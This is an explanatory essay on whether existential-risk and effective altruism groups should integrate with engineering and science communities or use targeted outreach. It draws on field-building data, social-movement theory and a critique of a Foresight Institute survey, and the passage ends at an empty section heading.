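# Reaching engineers and scientists about existential risk: merging communities or targeted outreach

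## Why existential-risk groups want engineers and scientists

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. People who study such risks usually have in mind advanced artificial intelligence (AI), pandemics (especially engineered ones) and nuclear war. A disaster that humanity could recover from does not count, however terrible it is. Nuclear war is a borderline case. *How Engineers can Contribute to Reducing the Risks from Nuclear War*, an article from the careers group High Impact Engineers, cites a model in which a war between the United States and Russia directly kills about 51 million people. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1919 killed roughly as many, and civilisation survived. A nuclear war might be existential if it caused a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities could block sunlight, cool the planet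 and make crops fail. Researchers still disagree about how likely and how severe a nuclear winter would be.

Much of the organised work on these risks began in or near effective altruism (EA), a movement and community that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Many effective altruists devote their money and careers to global health or animal welfare and give little thought to extinction. Those who do think about it are often motivated by longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. If the future could hold far more people than are alive today, even a small reduction in the chance of losing it is worth a great deal. People can also want to prevent extinction without accepting longtermism, because a catastrophe that caused it would kill everyone alive at the time.

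The effective altruism (EA) and existential-risk communities only partly overlap. In 2022 a commenter on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, responded to the article *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* by guessing that there were up to 10,000 engaged effective altruists, of whom perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 focused on longtermism or existential risk. This is one person's old guess, but it gives a sense of the proportions. Concern about the risks also extends well beyond EA. Katja Grace's 2023 survey of AI researchers, cited in 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, found that 70% wanted more priority for AI safety research, meaning work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Some of the people most alarmed about AI are openly hostile to EA. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI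 companies and that "humanists" should take the lead instead.

### A small field and how it grows

Field-building is work that increases the number and quality of people working on a problem, rather than work on the problem itself. It includes writing and teaching a curriculum, matching newcomers with mentors, running fellowships and conferences, and advising people on their careers. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with roots in EA, is itself a field-builder. Its guide, *AI safety fieldbuilding*, argues that field-builders can add more people to a field than they could by working in it themselves. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety with a staff of seven, has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full time in the field. If the courses made each of those 1,000 only about 10% more likely to end up there, BlueDot would be responsible for roughly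 100 careers, compared with the seven its staff could have had by working on AI safety directly.

The whole argument depends on the 10% figure, which is an assumption. Counting alumni doesn't measure a programme's counterfactual effect, the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. 80,000 Hours cites some better evidence, a survey by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work. More than 60% of the several hundred respondents said a particular field-building project played a major part in their choice of career. But the survey covered only people who had already joined the field, so it missed anyone the same projects had bored or put off.

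80,000 Hours estimates that the AI safety field grew from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. The later figure comes from a 2025 count of about 1,100 people, of whom some 600 did technical work and the rest did other work such as policy and advocacy. The count included only organisations that describe their work as AI safety, and 80,000 Hours suspects that it is too low, estimating that "a few thousand people" work on major AI risks. BlueDot's numbers also suggest an undercount. If nearly 1,000 of its former students hold full-time AI safety jobs, a total of 1,100 would mean that almost everyone in the field had taken its courses. Either the total is higher or BlueDot defines AI safety jobs broadly, and quite possibly both are true.

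Even the higher estimate is small compared with the AI industry's workforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and notes that Google's technical report on a single model, Gemini 1.5, lists 1,135 contributors. That is about as many people as the 2025 count found in all of AI safety. The paper also puts the number of professional software developers worldwide at 47 million. If one in ten thousand of them moved into AI safety, the field would gain 4,700 people.

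### What a technical professional can do

"Technical professional" here means anyone who works or trains in engineering, natural science, mathematics or computing, including academics. The case for recruiting them depends on there being work for them to do, so it helps to look at actual jobs.

In AI, one such job is evaluation. An evaluator builds a test environment and uses artificial prompts and scenarios to find out what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave. The evaluator can then add a safeguard and rerun the tests to see whether it works. This takes solid software engineering and careful experimental design, but no particular opinion about the far future. AI safety can also use security engineers, who protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) from theft, and hardware specialists, because some proposals for governing AI rely on safety features built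 into the chips.

A mechanical engineer who designs ventilation could help reduce the risk from pandemics. Many respiratory diseases spread through shared indoor air, so how quickly a building replaces or filters its air affects how many people one infected occupant exposes. An engineer can help write standards for building designers, or measure whether a filtration system clears the air as quickly as its maker promises. Materials scientists can similarly work on masks and protective suits.

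Engineers and scientists can help reduce the risk from nuclear weapons by studying satellite images. In recent years, analysts using commercial images have spotted rapid growth in the number of Chinese missile silos, discovered that North Korea was making more fissile material (the uranium or plutonium for a bomb), and mapped new Russian nuclear facilities in the Arctic. *How Engineers can Contribute to Reducing the Risks from Nuclear War* recommends this work to people with experience in data science, aerospace, manufacturing or nuclear power. It also suggests work on verification technology, the equipment and methods one country uses to check that another is keeping to an arms-control agreement.

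The article's best example of why expertise matters is the US government's misjudgement of a batch of aluminium tubes that Iraq imported in 2001. The government theorised that the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, and relied on that theory to justify the invasion that followed, but they were for conventional artillery rockets. Someone who knew manufacturing well might have interpreted the evidence better. However, the article concedes that politics played a part, and it is far from obvious that one more good engineer would have changed the decision.

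Technical skill without strategic understanding can also make matters worse. The same article advises engineers against improving missile defences. Nuclear powers hold back from attacking each other partly because they fear retaliation. A defence that weakens one side's ability to retaliate may push that side to build more missiles, or to fire sooner in a crisis, so a well-meaning engineer who works on missile defence could raise the risk of war. Technical people therefore need some strategic context as well as information about jobs, and much of the disagreement over outreach is about how they should get that context.

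The existential-risk community is short of engineers and scientists, at least in some areas. Generalist analysts do much of the nuclear research within EA, and *How Engineers can Contribute to Reducing the Risks from Nuclear War* describes technical experts there as "sparse". In AI safety, the shortage is mostly of people who are already very good at something, which is a reason to look beyond students. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) calls access to technical talent the bottleneck for safety work, which is too broad. Two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, expect fellowships to train around 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026 alone, and some vacancies draw hundreds of applicants, according to 80,000 Hours. However, only a small fraction of those applicants typically have what employers are looking for, and the strongest tend to receive several offers.

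### Who these people are

Engineers' and scientists' situations differ too much for one pitch to work for all of them.

Software engineers are the closest to existential-risk work, especially those in machine learning (ML), the branch of computing in which systems learn from data and the basis of modern AI. Many of them have already heard the arguments about AI risk, sometimes in a garbled or irritating form, and have made up their minds. They are also expensive to hire, because AI companies can pay some employees millions of dollars, which safety organisations can't match. Civil and mechanical engineers are more likely not to have heard the arguments. Those who go to an EA meeting may find economists, policy people and programmers, but nobody who can tell a bridge designer what to do next.

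Employment matters as much as discipline. Academics have some freedom to choose problems, but they need publications, grants and the respect of colleagues, all of which are harder to get if their topic looks eccentric. Staff in industry mostly work on what their employer assigns, often under confidentiality agreements, and some of their employers are building the technology in question. Many other people sell technical labour by contract. *How much technical talent is there?* looks for ML researchers among the employees of consulting firms, estimating their number from LinkedIn profiles and then testing their abilities in a work trial lasting several days. This route depends less on the recruit's beliefs than any other kind of recruitment described here. If it works, a funder could buy safety research from people who have never thought about existential risk and have no interest in doing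 so.

Career stage also matters. A student can change direction and lose only a summer, and much of the existing outreach (university groups, reading courses, fellowships) suits students. A mid-career professional with ten or more years in a field may have to give up seniority, salary and a hard-earned reputation, but can often do work that a recent graduate cannot. 80,000 Hours describes AI safety as having many early-career people and few seasoned managers, so experienced staff sometimes end up managing whether or not they are suited to it.

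### What has changed since 2022

Engineers are now being approached about these subjects at a time when the public is more worried about AI than it was a few years ago. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that in Pew Research Center surveys, the share of US adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. The question covers every kind of worry, including worry about jobs, so the results show general unease but give little indication of how many people fear extinction.

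EA's reputation has suffered more. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been among the movement's biggest donors and most famous adherents, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Most of the public barely noticed the connection because they had never heard of EA. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023) found that awareness fell to between 1% and 3% once pollsters checked whether respondents really knew the term, with no dramatic change since May 2022. By late 2026 the movement was much more exposed, and critics were attacking it from several sides. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Trump administration has attacked EA for promoting AI "doom". From the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, calls it a justification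 for the hoarding of wealth in Silicon Valley. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects that the stock-market debut of the AI company Anthropic has made a number of effective altruists and sympathisers very rich. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) adds accusations of cult-like behaviour.

An engineer who reads the news may well have first heard of EA from someone attacking it. It is hard to know whether that does lasting damage to recruitment. 80,000 Hours thinks people rarely give up on AI safety because of one bad impression, but it admits that those who never get involved are difficult to survey. It also warns that the most capable people may be the easiest to discourage, since they have high standards and good alternatives.

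That leaves existential-risk groups with a choice between integration and targeted outreach. Integration means merging or heavily overlapping a technical community with the EA or existential-risk community through shared events, membership and ideas. Targeted outreach means approaching a defined technical group with material fitted to its work, without involving the movement.

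## What counts as integration and what counts as targeted outreach

Suppose an organiser who worries about pandemics wants ventilation engineers to help. The organiser could try integration by inviting a dozen of them to a weekend conference on existential risk, where they would hear talks on engineered viruses and the far future, eat dinner with people who work on AI and nuclear war, and be invited to the next event. For targeted outreach, the organiser could instead find a respected ventilation engineer to speak at a trade association's annual meeting about how fast buildings clear infectious particles from the air, and to ask the audience to help test a filtration standard.

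The two plans differ in who delivers the message, what it leads with, where people hear it, and what the speaker wants them to join or do afterwards. These choices are separate, and many real programmes combine elements of both plans. For instance, a committed effective altruist could give the trade association talk, or the ventilation engineer could open it with an argument for longtermism.

### The four questions

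In integration, the messengers usually belong to the EA or existential-risk community, and part of what they offer is access to it. In targeted outreach, the ideal messenger is someone the engineers or scientists already see as a colleague. An outsider can also do it, but has to learn enough about their work to say something useful about it.

Integration and targeted outreach differ in their frame, the idea a message leads with. Integration tends to lead with the community's shared ideas, such as doing the most good or preventing extinction. These apply to everybody, so the same introduction can serve a chemist and a programmer. Targeted outreach leads with something from the group's own work, such as an unsolved technical problem or a way someone could misuse the technology. It can still mention extinction, as long as the connection to the work is clear.

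Integration brings people into shared spaces, such as conferences, online forums and offices. Targeted outreach goes to places the group already uses, including its journals, professional meetings and inboxes. This distinction is separate from whether an event covers one cause or many. *Effective Altruism as Coordination & Field Incubation* contrasts conferences for people who haven't yet chosen a cause with conferences that go deeper into a single one. A biosecurity conference full of effective altruists covers one cause, but inviting a microbiologist to it is still integration because it brings her into another community.

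What the speaker wants from the listener is the most important of the four, because the definitions depend on it. In integration, the speaker wants the listener to become part of the community, which means coming back, making friends and taking on at least some of its ideas. In targeted outreach, the speaker wants the listener to do something that doesn't require joining, such as reading a paper, taking up a research problem or changing a specification.

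An activity counts as integration if it aims to create a lasting overlap between two communities' people, events and ideas. Targeted outreach can involve people and money from the effective altruism (EA) movement, as long as it doesn't ask anyone to join. An effective altruist who sends a chip designer a paper on chip security and asks for comments is doing targeted outreach, even if an EA funder pays for it. A famous chip designer who urges colleagues to join the local EA group is promoting integration.

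The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial technology, describes what integration would involve in its post *Preliminary investigations on if STEM and EA communities could benefit from more overlap*. It proposes bringing more effective altruism (EA) ideas into scientific discussions, telling effective altruists what new technologies may soon be able to do, and improving coordination between technologists and risk researchers. Each community would learn from the other, so integration is more than recruitment. However, some of Foresight's suggestions don't need a merged community. For example, identifying technologies that would make a particular field safer and encouraging people in that field to work on them could just as well be targeted outreach.

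A co-director of High Impact Engineers, commenting on the post in a personal capacity, preferred to get technical professionals working on existential risks without integrating the communities. They also objected that there isn't really a "STEM community", because STEM professionals have such different skills and interests. This is a problem for integration, which needs a community to merge with. It is also why targeted outreach has to start from a defined group, such as people who design ventilation for hospitals, rather than "scientists", which is too broad.

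Another commenter suggested connecting engineers with the existential-risk community instead of with EA more broadly. This might well be a better plan, but it is still integration. It changes which community they would join and which ideas they would hear first.

People in EA also argue over whether their community should be "cause-first" or "member-first". That is a choice between goals, whereas integration and targeted outreach are methods, but the two choices are easily confused. In *Should the EA community be cause-first or member-first?*, a cause-first organiser wants more people doing good AI safety work, whether or not they accept EA principles, while a member-first organiser wants more people to understand and accept the principles, whatever they work on. A cause-first organiser may still choose integration, believing that people work harder on a problem when their friends work on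 it too. A member-first organiser has much less use for targeted outreach, because it doesn't produce members.

### Activities that resemble the two strategies

Collaboration is the activity people most often confuse with integration. A virologist and a risk analyst can write a report together and then return to their separate professional lives. If they start attending each other's conferences and recruiting each other's students, the communities have begun to overlap. Somebody could easily want collaboration without overlap, or the reverse, but the Foresight post switches between the two terms. It reports that nearly everyone its author spoke to favoured more "overlap", then describes the one dissenter as seeing no use for more "collaboration" in AI.

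An organisation can change its name without changing whether it pursues integration or targeted outreach. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published in Transformer, notes that the funder Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. (Transformer is a publication about AI, and Coefficient Giving is its main funder.) A new name may make an organisation's emails more welcome to people who dislike the old one, but under either name, inviting an engineer to a community retreat is integration and asking about a circuit is targeted outreach.

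General public campaigning addresses everyone. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses protests such as Stop the AI Race, and criticises a technical community for raising the alarm before it had built a coalition with broad appeal. Engineers may attend such a protest, but they do so as citizens, and the speeches have to make sense to people who have never programmed. A campaign becomes targeted outreach only when it prepares something for a particular profession, such as a briefing for chip designers on what they could refuse to build.

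Recruitment for one job can look almost identical to targeted outreach, since both may begin with a message to a carefully chosen stranger. If the stranger says no, a recruiter moves on to the next candidate, whereas outreach may still have achieved something, because the stranger now knows about the problem and may mention it to a colleague or choose a different project next year. Hiring ML researchers from consulting firms to do safety research counts as recruitment.

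### Five hard cases

The table applies the four questions to five types of activity. The answers describe a typical version of each.

| Case | Who carries the message | What it leads with | Where | What it asks for | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineers' group that lives inside EA | Engineers who are also effective altruists | Doing good through engineering | EA events and forums, some universities | A change of career, and often membership of the group | Mixed, closer to integration |
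| An AI safety student club run by EA members | Students from the EA group | AI risk | A university campus | Club membership and a reading course | Mixed |
| A cold email to a conference author | A stranger, often from a field-building group | The author's own paper | The author's inbox | A reply, a call or some reading | Targeted outreach |
| A fellowship that mixes technologists with risk researchers | Both groups | The promise and dangers of a technology | A shared programme | Joint projects and lasting ties | Integration |
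| A physicist lecturing other physicists | A colleague | A risk that physics helps to explain | A physics department or meeting | Attention, and perhaps a research or policy task | Targeted outreach |

The engineers' group is hard to classify because it has two audiences. Some are effective altruists who happen to be engineers, and helping them choose a project is a service to existing members rather than integration or outreach. Others are engineering students who have never heard of EA. With them, the group is doing targeted outreach if it gives them a list of engineering problems to work on, and integration if it invites them to an introductory EA course.

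The definitions leave a gap, because the student club fits both. It may never mention EA, so it counts as targeted outreach as far as EA is concerned, but it also asks students to join a community whose members worry about existential risk, which is integration into AI safety. The two kinds of club can have considerable overlap in staff. The moderator of *Community building in effective altruism (panel discussion)*, for example, was leading Stanford AI Alignment after leading Stanford Effective Altruism. The classification should depend on whether the AI club's keenest members are steered towards the EA club, not on shared staff, because one person can run two clubs in quite different ways.

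A cold email is the easiest of the five to classify, but also the easiest to pass off as targeted outreach. If the sender praises the recipient's paper in one sentence and then pastes in three paragraphs about longtermism, the email is general campaigning, because the material doesn't fit the recipient's work.

The fellowship would be ordinary collaboration if it paid only for joint projects. Foresight plans for its own fellowship to include both grants for joint research and "high-trust community-building" among the participants, which puts the programme firmly on the side of integration.

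The physicist's lecture is still targeted outreach even if the lecturer is privately a devoted effective altruist. Outsiders often can't tell whether a speaker belongs to a movement. *The Organization of Expert Activism* (Frickel, Torcasso and Anderson, 2015) uses the term "shadow mobilization" for experts' activity in social movements where they are hard to see. This makes it awkward for researchers to classify outreach by who delivers it, which is another reason to classify it by what the lecturer asks for.

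A series of targeted activities can also add up to integration over time. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities under one umbrella. The channels it identifies include career advice, web forums, research papers and prize competitions. Entrants to a prize competition only have to submit a solution, but if the winners then get jobs, friends and funding from the people who set the problem, they may be part of the same community a few years later.

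### What sociologists would predict

Sociologists have studied for decades how movements recruit, but have seldom focused on engineers. Snow, Rochford and colleagues (1986), in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, drew on fieldwork with two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements. They argued that people take part once their interests, values and beliefs fit a movement's goals and ideology. They called this fit frame alignment and described four ways of producing it.

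*Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000), a review by two of the same sociologists, defines all four. *Frame bridging* links a movement to people who share its view of a problem but have had no connection with it. *Frame amplification* strengthens a value people already hold. *Frame extension* widens the movement's stated concerns to include things potential recruits care about. *Frame transformation* replaces old understandings with new ones.

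Targeted outreach relies mostly on bridging and amplification. A ventilation engineer already believes that buildings shouldn't make people ill, and may only need to learn that someone is working on pandemics and wants help. The theory predicts that outreach will be quick and take little effort where people already share the relevant belief, and will fail where they don't. An ML researcher who considers extinction from AI absurd would need frame transformation, which one talk is unlikely to achieve. Longer contact inside a community might achieve it, which is a point in favour of integration.

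Integration also tends to involve frame extension, because a movement that wants to absorb engineers has to take up their concerns. Benford and Snow report that extension has caused disputes within movements over ideological purity, efficiency and turf. Some existing members of a merged community are therefore likely to complain that it has lost its focus.

Benford and Snow also argue that a frame is more persuasive, or "resonant", when the speaker is credible and when the frame is close to the audience's daily experience. In the 1980s, peace groups had former members of the defence establishment argue for nuclear disarmament because they were harder to dismiss than activists. Ketelaars (2016), in *What strikes the responsive chord*, tested the point about daily experience and found that protest frames resonated more when they appealed to everyday life than when they were abstract, technical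 or distant. Although air-change rates are technical, they are part of a ventilation engineer's everyday life and the far future is not, so the finding probably favours targeted outreach.

The theory offers some support for both approaches. Benford and Snow cite a hypothesis, from a study of two West German protest campaigns, that a frame covering more problems can mobilise more kinds of people, provided the problems plausibly connect. If so, a broad movement such as EA could reach professions that a narrow technical pitch would miss. They also describe how disarmament activists who stressed the severity and urgency of the nuclear threat came to feel less able to act on it, and kept going by appealing to duty. Targeted outreach can offset that helplessness with a concrete task, while integration can offer a shared sense of duty, which may last longer.

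These predictions should not carry much weight. Benford (1997) complained that the field had too few systematic empirical studies, and many of the propositions in the 2000 review still begin with the word "hypothetically".

In *Bowling Alone*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (2000) distinguishes between bonding and bridging ties. Bonding ties connect similar people in inward-looking groups, such as country clubs or ethnic fraternal organisations. Bridging ties connect people across social divides. ("Frame bridging" instead links people's ideas, and can happen between strangers.) According to Putnam, bonding is good for solidarity and mutual support but can also produce hostility to outsiders, while bridging is better for spreading information and reaching resources outside the group. He stresses that these are matters of degree, and that many groups do both.

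Targeted outreach creates bridging ties, usually weak ones. On Putnam's account, these ties should carry news of a problem into a profession efficiently but do little to support someone who gives up a good salary to work on it. Integration starts with bridging and becomes bonding if it succeeds, because the newcomers become insiders. They then have plenty of support but may lose touch with the colleagues they were supposed to influence.

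AI safety already shows some of this. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone already known than to vet a stranger from the internet. Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, compared academics' wariness of the field to the suspicion people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. Two remarks aren't enough to show that close ties caused the wariness, since many academics also thought the ideas were wrong.

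Scott Frickel and Neil Gross developed the theory that comes closest to the subject. Their 2005 article deals with "scientific/intellectual movements", which *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) quotes them as defining as collective efforts to pursue a research programme "in the face of resistance" from other scientists or intellectuals. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, sets out their four propositions:

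- Such a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status figures are unhappy with the main tendencies in their field.
- It is more likely to succeed when it has access to resources such as funding, jobs and prestige.
- It does better the more access it has to places where its members can have sustained contact with potential recruits.
- Its success depends on framing its ideas to resonate with the concerns of people in the field.

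The fourth proposition supports targeted outreach, particularly as Frickel and Gross put intellectual identity at the centre of framing. A physicist who thinks of physics as a search for hard problems will respond to a hard problem. The third proposition supports it less, because Frickel and Gross describe recruiting through "sustained" contact in laboratories, conferences, research retreats and academic departments. One email or guest lecture doesn't qualify. Integration provides sustained contact by design, but the theory doesn't require the contact to happen inside the movement. A sympathetic professor with a laboratory and a steady supply of graduate students would do at least as well. The first two propositions also favour people who already have standing and money in the field, and a visiting effective altruist usually has no standing there and no jobs to offer.

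Frickel and Gross based their theory on case studies, and Frickel told Muehlhauser that it was "still under development" as a practical recipe. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* adds that the theory is a set of generalisations about helpful conditions, with little on how particular institutions bring about change. It also applies only where a field resists. AI safety met plenty of resistance from academics who thought it fringe, so the theory fits it fairly well. Few ventilation engineers would object to cleaner air, so someone who wants their help may not need a movement.

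## The case for merging the communities

In April 2023 the Foresight Institute argued for integration in *Preliminary investigations on if STEM and EA communities could benefit from more overlap*. Foresight's community consists mainly of scientists and entrepreneurs in neurotechnology, nanotechnology, longevity, space technology and computing. The institute had taken part in EA events since about 2015, but it received very little money from EA sources and didn't consider itself an EA organisation. It therefore knew both communities fairly well, though it also stood to gain if they wanted a go-between.

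### The argument

People who build a technology know what it can do today and can make a decent guess at what it will do in a few years. Risk researchers have studied how technologies could cause a catastrophe and what might prevent one. Foresight thinks each group lacks the other's knowledge. For instance, a neurotechnologist may never have considered how a government could abuse a brain implant, and a risk researcher may worry for years about a device that nobody can build.

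A good report or guest lecture could fix that, but Foresight's case for lasting contact also depends on two other premises. The first is that contact will build trust, so that when a technology matures and its dangers become urgent, the people who understand it will already know risk researchers and be willing to work with them. The second is that mixed groups will spot technologies that would make a field safer, which scientists could then develop before the dangerous ones.

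The premise that researchers don't know about the risks is doubtful. When a commenter asked how aware Foresight's researchers were of them, the post's author replied that they generally knew about the risks but got absorbed in their daily work. The author thought they might not see the risks as their responsibility, or might feel powerless to do anything. If so, telling them more about the dangers won't achieve much. Spending time with people who take the dangers seriously might change their priorities, which favors merging the communities. But someone who feels powerless may only need a useful task and a grant to pay for it, and targeted outreach can offer both.

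### Developing the safer technology first

Differential technology development means developing safety-improving technologies first. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. When Bostrom announced the paper in May 2001, he said he had presented it at a Foresight gathering, so contact between the two communities is about as old as the idea.

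Changing the order in which technologies arrive is appealing because banning them is difficult. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg reviews historical attempts at bans and finds that they can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight. The US government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s largely failed because code is easy to copy across borders. Where a ban would fail, changing the order may still help. Sandberg suggests that if vaccines had come before long-range sea voyages, the Americas could have avoided massive epidemics.

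Biology has examples of the main ways to do this. Companies that make DNA to order can make the technology itself safer by getting better at screening requests for dangerous sequences. A vaccine against a whole class of viruses would limit the damage from an accident in risky virus research without changing the research itself. Scientists can also look for a substitute. Some have proposed using a transmissible virus to spread vaccines among wild animals. A delivery method without the virus could bring the same benefit with less danger.

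All this requires somebody to predict what a technology will do. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) argue in *Differential technology development* that the approach depends on being able to foresee impacts and influence timing, and find that both are "sometimes viable". Sandberg gives an example of a failed prediction. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev, working in the Soviet Union, studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Officials told him that the work had no significant military or economic value, and the censors allowed its publication. American engineers then translated it and used it in the stealth bomber project. Foresight's proposal is meant to prevent such mistakes by bringing together people with technical and strategic knowledge. However, the Soviet censors had Ufimtsev's manuscript and still missed its importance, so contact with technical work doesn't guarantee that people will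 foresee its uses.

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, raises the more serious problem that thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about which technologies are defensive. Some told Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces obviously are, because they could help humans keep up with advanced AI, while others said they obviously aren't, because a company or government could use them to control people. Foresight has taken a side by offering, in *AI for safety and science nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area*, to fund work on these interfaces for their potential to improve humanity's "defensive position".

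Opinions about which technologies reduce risk also shift with fashion. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence early, partly because it could reduce the risks from nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as risk-reducing, and wonders whether the classification follows whichever danger people are discussing most. He proposes continually re-evaluating each technology, using independent judgements from diverse sources. This is a problem for merging the communities, because people who share friends, conferences and funders are less likely to judge independently.

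Differential technology development, the idea Foresight hoped integration would spread, can also spread through targeted outreach, without a merger. In *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, Sandbrink and colleagues explain that people had discussed the idea widely, but only "within a limited community", and that they wanted to make it accessible to other researchers and policymakers. They did so by writing an academic paper for the existing literature on responsible innovation.

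### Foresight's evidence

Foresight gathered opinions from the risk side in about 20 individual meetings at two EA Global conferences. The interviewees were mid-level and senior people who researched existential risks, mainly from AI and biology, or coordinated programmes to reduce them. All of them saw a gap between the communities, and all but one thought more overlap would be useful. Foresight warns that the answers were so alike that the phrasing of the questions may have led people to agree. The venue also limits the evidence, because people at an EA conference already find the EA community worth their time. Their answers can't show whether a chemist who has never been to one would want to go.

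Foresight tried to get the technical side's views by sending the survey to about 1,800 people in its own community, and 41 answered. The table converts the published percentages into approximate numbers of people.

| Answer | Share | People (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar with EA, existential risk or longtermism | 78% | 32 |
| A little familiar | 19% | 8 |
| Not aware of them | 3% | 1 |
| A STEM professional | 86% | 35 |
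| Involved with the EA community | 45% | 18 |
| These ideas have far to go in mainstream science and technology | 90% | 37 |
| Both communities could benefit from more interaction | 80% | 33 |

The response rate was 41 out of 1,800, or about 2.3%. Jessica Wen, the High Impact Engineers co-director who commented on the post, had heard that around 10% was normal, or 180 answers. If Foresight had picked the 41 at random and they had all replied, the sample would have been large enough to show that a clear majority of the community was in favour, since the margin of error on the 80% would be about 12 percentage points either way.

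But the respondents chose themselves. The survey's title was "Help Foresight improve our work on existential risks", so people who already cared about existential risk had the most reason to open it. The Foresight post acknowledges this selection bias. The 33 or so people who favoured more interaction were only 1.8% of those who received the survey. About 98% of recipients didn't respond, so the community's overall view depends almost entirely on what they think. If 40% of the other 1,759 recipients favoured more interaction, support across the whole community would be about 41%, reversing the survey's result.

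The 18 effective altruists among the respondents don't account for all the support for more interaction. Even if all of them said yes, about 15 of the other 23 respondents, or roughly 65%, must have said yes too. So there was some enthusiasm outside EA, at least among people willing to answer a survey about existential risk.

The author suggested that the low response might mean few people in Foresight's community had heard of existential risk. It could just as well mean that they had heard of it and weren't interested, or that they ignore surveys.

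The wording of the questions is another weakness. Someone who opposes longtermism could agree that it has far to go in mainstream science, so the 90% doesn't show whether technical people want these ideas. The 80% agreed only that both communities "could benefit from more interaction", which could mean a merger, a joint workshop or one lecture a year.

The reasons people gave don't settle the question either. Many respondents said that STEM professionals hadn't heard of these ideas and needed to. Others wanted technologists' help in building solutions, or hoped for more engagement with policy and long-term investment. Targeted outreach could help with the first two aims, for example through talks at professional meetings and job offers. One respondent already promoted similar principles at work by appealing to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which is closer to targeted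 outreach than to merging. Even if all 1,800 people had answered, the survey couldn't have shown which strategy is better.

### Objections to a merger

Wen's objection that there is no single STEM community applies to the survey as well as to the strategy. Pooling everyone's answers hides which fields already have close ties with EA and which have none. The author agreed, and said that a rewritten post would make clear that the survey covered only the Foresight community. The argument is then narrower but still holds, because Foresight has a community with technical groups that meet every month, and somebody could merge it with EA. It is unclear whether the lessons would apply to hospital engineers.

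Wen also worried that EA is already overwhelmingly white and male, and that overlapping with a similar group could turn it into a "boy's club". Only one woman answered the survey. The author agreed that Foresight's community was male-dominated and said its all-female team was trying to change that. Targeted outreach has an advantage here because an organiser can start with a profession that has a different demographic make-up.

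Several respondents thought the communities already overlapped a lot, and they had a point. By May 2023, EA had separate groups for engineers, medics, software engineers, data scientists, and mathematicians and physicists. *Announcing two events around EAG London in collaboration*, a joint notice from these groups, says that EA attracts and keeps a lot of STEM people, "perhaps to a fault". One of the two events was a social evening that required an EA Global ticket, so it mostly introduced existing members to each other.

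Foresight could answer that someone with a science degree may not know what the leading laboratories in another field are building. The overlap is also uneven across fields. According to the same notice, software engineers kept approaching High Impact Engineers, which could do little for them because it serves other kinds of engineers. So the objection is strong for software and much weaker for materials science or nanotechnology.

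One respondent feared diluting the EA community's energy. Sociologists would recognise this worry, since when movements widen their concerns, members often quarrel over the new ones. David Nash, another commenter, said that EA has many seemingly disconnected ideas and that most people will care about only some of them. He suggested also connecting technical people with organisations less tied to EA, such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative and CEPI, which supports vaccine development. A virologist could then work on pandemics without hearing about animal welfare, and EA wouldn't have to accommodate the virologist's other interests.

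The most interesting objection to merging is about resilience. One respondent valued Foresight because it was close to EA without belonging to it. Foresight would welcome someone whose expertise in neurotechnology might not get them into EA Global, so people would still be working on neurotechnology if EA turned out to be wrong about it.

Suppose five funders judge projects independently, and each recognises a good safety project 30% of the time. The chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If they merge or come to think alike, the chance drops towards 30%. But independence is dangerous when one group can do harm alone. If each of five laboratories has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release a dangerous organism, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Sandberg discusses both sides of this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, and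 notes that pooling information would make the laboratories' judgements more accurate. Laboratories can pool information without merging, so on balance the arithmetic supports separate institutions that share information.

Wen agreed with Foresight's proposed next steps, such as sending risk researchers to technical events and running introductory sessions on existential risk, but preferred to draw technical people into the work without merging the communities. This preference was an intuition, supported by some encouraging early sessions with university engineers, and the evidence for it was no more rigorous than the evidence for Foresight's view.

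### Whether to look for common ground

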